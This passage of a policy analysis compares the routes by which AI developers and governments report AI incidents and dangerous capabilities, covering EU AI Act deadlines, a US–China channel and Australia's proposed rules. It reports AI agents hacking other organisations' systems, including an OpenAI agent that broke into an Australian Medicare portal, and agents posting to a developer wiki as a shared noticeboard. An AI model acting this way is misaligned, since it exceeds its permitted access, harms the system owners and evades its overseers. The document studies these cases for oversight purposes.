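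Article 55 of the Act separately requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines these incidents by their consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code sets specific deadlines for these reports, which normally run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

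| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The first cases came just as the enforcement powers took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and on 31 July 2026 Commission officials said both companies had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both developers are foreign to the EU, and they informed the Commission before it could fine them for failing to do so.

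In a later, less reassuring case, four researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems were using DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as their own noticeboard. They counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, but would not say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported promptly.

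Employees and contractors of model developers can also write to the AI Office anonymously, in any EU language, through a secure inbox. An engineer could use it to report a dangerous capability that a company was hiding, though this would take unusual determination. The Seoul commitments include no equivalent channel.

### What EU law leaves out

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. The exemption is already in dispute. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission found the companies' voluntary answers about the summer's incidents inadequate and demanded more information. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers incidents during pre-release tests, but a Commission official said it can apply when a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

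Constantin (2026) also reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Even the official's broader reading would not help when a model crosses a capability threshold because, unlike a break-in, an unreleased model that can design a pathogen has no effects outside the laboratory until somebody uses or steals it.

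The European Commission might learn little about the pathogen model that the Californian developer shelved. If the company had planned to sell the model in Europe, it would probably have notified the Commission that the model met the size threshold for notification. It would not have to file a Model Report, because it never placed the model on the market, or an incident report, because no incident had occurred. The AI Office would know that the model existed, but not that the company had judged it too dangerous to release.

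If the company had never intended to offer the model in Europe, the Commission would not receive even the first notice. Keeping a model off the European market does little to protect Europeans, since someone elsewhere could still use it to attack them.

The EU AI Act does not require the Commission to warn governments outside the EU about a model, however serious the danger. Article 78 requires officials to protect confidential information, but allows them to share it where necessary with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. The Commission's AI Office could therefore choose to warn the Japanese government about an American model if Japan had such an arrangement.

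### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Five days later, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

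InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify a message or what information each side would share.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent accessing websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce many more messages, because agents broke into several organisations' systems in 2026 without causing anything as serious as a hospital shutdown.

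Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no system that generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Without such a requirement, an American company can keep a discovery to itself, leaving Washington unable to warn Beijing about it.

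On 10 November Bessent said the US and China had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other, and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). His wording suggests the channel was not yet in use, almost seven weeks after the summit.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent afterwards highlighted their agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. It does not mention the incident channel. The Chinese account included a general promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Neither report describes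 a separate session of the dialogue, though the two governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the exchange due by November.

Rivalry limits what the two governments will tell each other through the channel. In the same interview about Shenzhen, Bessent called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. A government that treats its companies' most capable models as a strategic advantage is unlikely to describe an unreleased one to its main competitor. It has a better reason to report an accident, because the other side might otherwise mistake it for a deliberate attack.

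### The routes compared

| Route | Who informs | About what event | Whom | By when | Under what confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Developer | Release of a model | Everyone | No deadline in the Seoul text | Public, without sensitive details |
| Testing agreement | Developer, by giving access | Developer's own choice | An AI safety institute | As agreed | As agreed |
| Institutes' network | An institute | None fixed | Other institutes | No general deadline | Depends on agreements with developers |
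| Frontier Model Forum | A member company | Flaws, threats or capabilities of concern | Other members | None published | Confidential, for listed uses only |
| EU notice | Developer | Model qualifies as having systemic risk, usually by its training computation | European Commission | Two weeks | Protected by law, apart from a public list of models |
| EU Model Report | Developer that signed the Code | Placing the model on the EU market | AI Office | By that date, or up to 15 business days later | Protected by law |
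| EU incident report | Developer | Serious incident | AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Protected by law |
| US–China channel | Either government | "Serious incidents", undefined | The other government | Not announced | Not announced |

### Astra: a crossing that everyone could read about

OpenAI publicly disclosed its suspicion about Astra on 7 August and its confirmation on 1 September. The Chinese, Kenyan and Japanese governments could therefore learn of both when the American government did, unless OpenAI had told American officials earlier. In the August post, OpenAI promised to test the model with government agencies but did not say whether any of them already knew.

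European law did not require either announcement. A model as advanced as Astra almost certainly used enough computation to count as having systemic risk, so OpenAI had to notify the Commission if it planned to offer the model in Europe. But that notice would have concerned the model's size, and Article 52 did not require another when OpenAI began to suspect that Astra could break into well-defended systems. Under the Code, the AI Office was entitled to the test results only once OpenAI placed the model on the EU market.

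The other routes were even less useful. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers offensive cyber capabilities, but under it OpenAI would have informed only its competitors. The US–China channel did not exist in August, and a test result would probably not have counted as an incident anyway.

Publishing therefore gave foreign governments the earliest warning they could count on, and OpenAI issued that warning before it was certain. But the warning gave little detail. An official in Nigeria could learn that such a model existed, but not which kinds of software it broke most easily or which systems to repair first. A government with access to the model could have investigated both questions itself.

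Companies also may not be this open every time. OpenAI meant to release Astra, so it would eventually have had to explain its restrictions on the model. A company that shelves a dangerous model never has to give such an explanation.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. The dates below come mainly from government emails and text messages described in the Australian Computer Society's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. They are in Australian time, which is why some reports date the breach to 18 June.

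| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 88 |
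| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found the breach only when it reviewed billions of agent runs after the attack on Hugging Face. The further 29-day delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister without mentioning the breach. Kwon said Altman had not known about it, although others at the company had.

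Nobody had told OpenAI whom to contact, so it wrote to an agency address meant for security tips from the public. Almost a day and a half passed before anyone read the message, and the news took another eight days to get from the agency to the prime minister's office. Australia's AI Safety Institute was among the last to find out, though one might expect it to hear first. A list of national contact points, like the one under the nuclear accident convention, would have removed some of this delay at very little cost.

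Australian officials were also reluctant to spread the news. On 18 September the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, which was understandable while staff were still repairing the system. But if another country ran a portal with the same weakness, its government would also have had to wait to learn about it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged at the inquiry that they decide for themselves whether to tell authorities about such breaches. Kwon said OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, which includes OpenAI, had advised in May that reporting deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis, because early reports may be unreliable. A company can follow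 both approaches by sending a short warning first and a full report later, as the EU's Code requires. If the portal had belonged to a European government and the Code had applied to a model in testing, OpenAI might have had five days to send that first warning.

The Medicare breach was an incident rather than the crossing of a capability threshold, so it is poor evidence of how long OpenAI would take to report a dangerous capability. Developers test for capabilities deliberately and know the result when the test ends, whereas this breach sat unnoticed in old records. In Astra's case, OpenAI published when it had only a suspicion, five days before the date by which its staff had documented the breach.

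In other respects, crossing a capability threshold is harder to report than a break-in. The victim of a break-in is the obvious party to tell and might find traces of it, though Kwon agreed that Australia might never have noticed this one. A model that can design a pathogen has no particular victim, and a foreign government could not discover the model by searching its own computers. The news took 83 days to reach a government whose own website an agent had hacked, so a government with no such connection to a model can hardly rely on hearing sooner.

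OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. A company can evidently handle the paperwork of contacting many foreign bodies, which weakens the argument that a duty to inform foreign governments would be unworkable.

### Australia's proposed duty

The breach led Australia to plan its own reporting duty. On 12 October a parliamentary committee advised the prime minister to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings as well as incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government announced mandatory rules for frontier AI companies operating in Australia, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and notify the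 government of incidents "rapidly".

Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the announcement included no draft law, starting date or thresholds for deciding which companies it would cover. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an internal review, including one to consider fixed deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents.

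The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines for incident reports, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Another proposal would stop regulators from using certain information that companies were required to report as grounds for penalties, though regulators could still investigate independently. This would partly address the Forum's worry that fear of punishment makes companies share less.

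The proposed notice, like the EU's incident rules, covers events, so a dangerous test result alone would not trigger it. The committee's embedded experts would be more useful for detecting such results. With the "employee-like access" the committee recommends, an evaluator could learn that a model had crossed a capability threshold at about the same time as the company's staff, whether or not the company planned to release the model.

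The committee suggested that companies training their models abroad could meet the requirements through the network of AI safety institutes. A British or American evaluator might then report to Australia, and the network would have a duty to pass on findings, which it now lacks. But the home government would have to allow this, and the American government might object to a foreign state receiving regular reports from inside OpenAI. The committee's recommendations do not change the law, and the Australian government does not expect to legislate before 2027.
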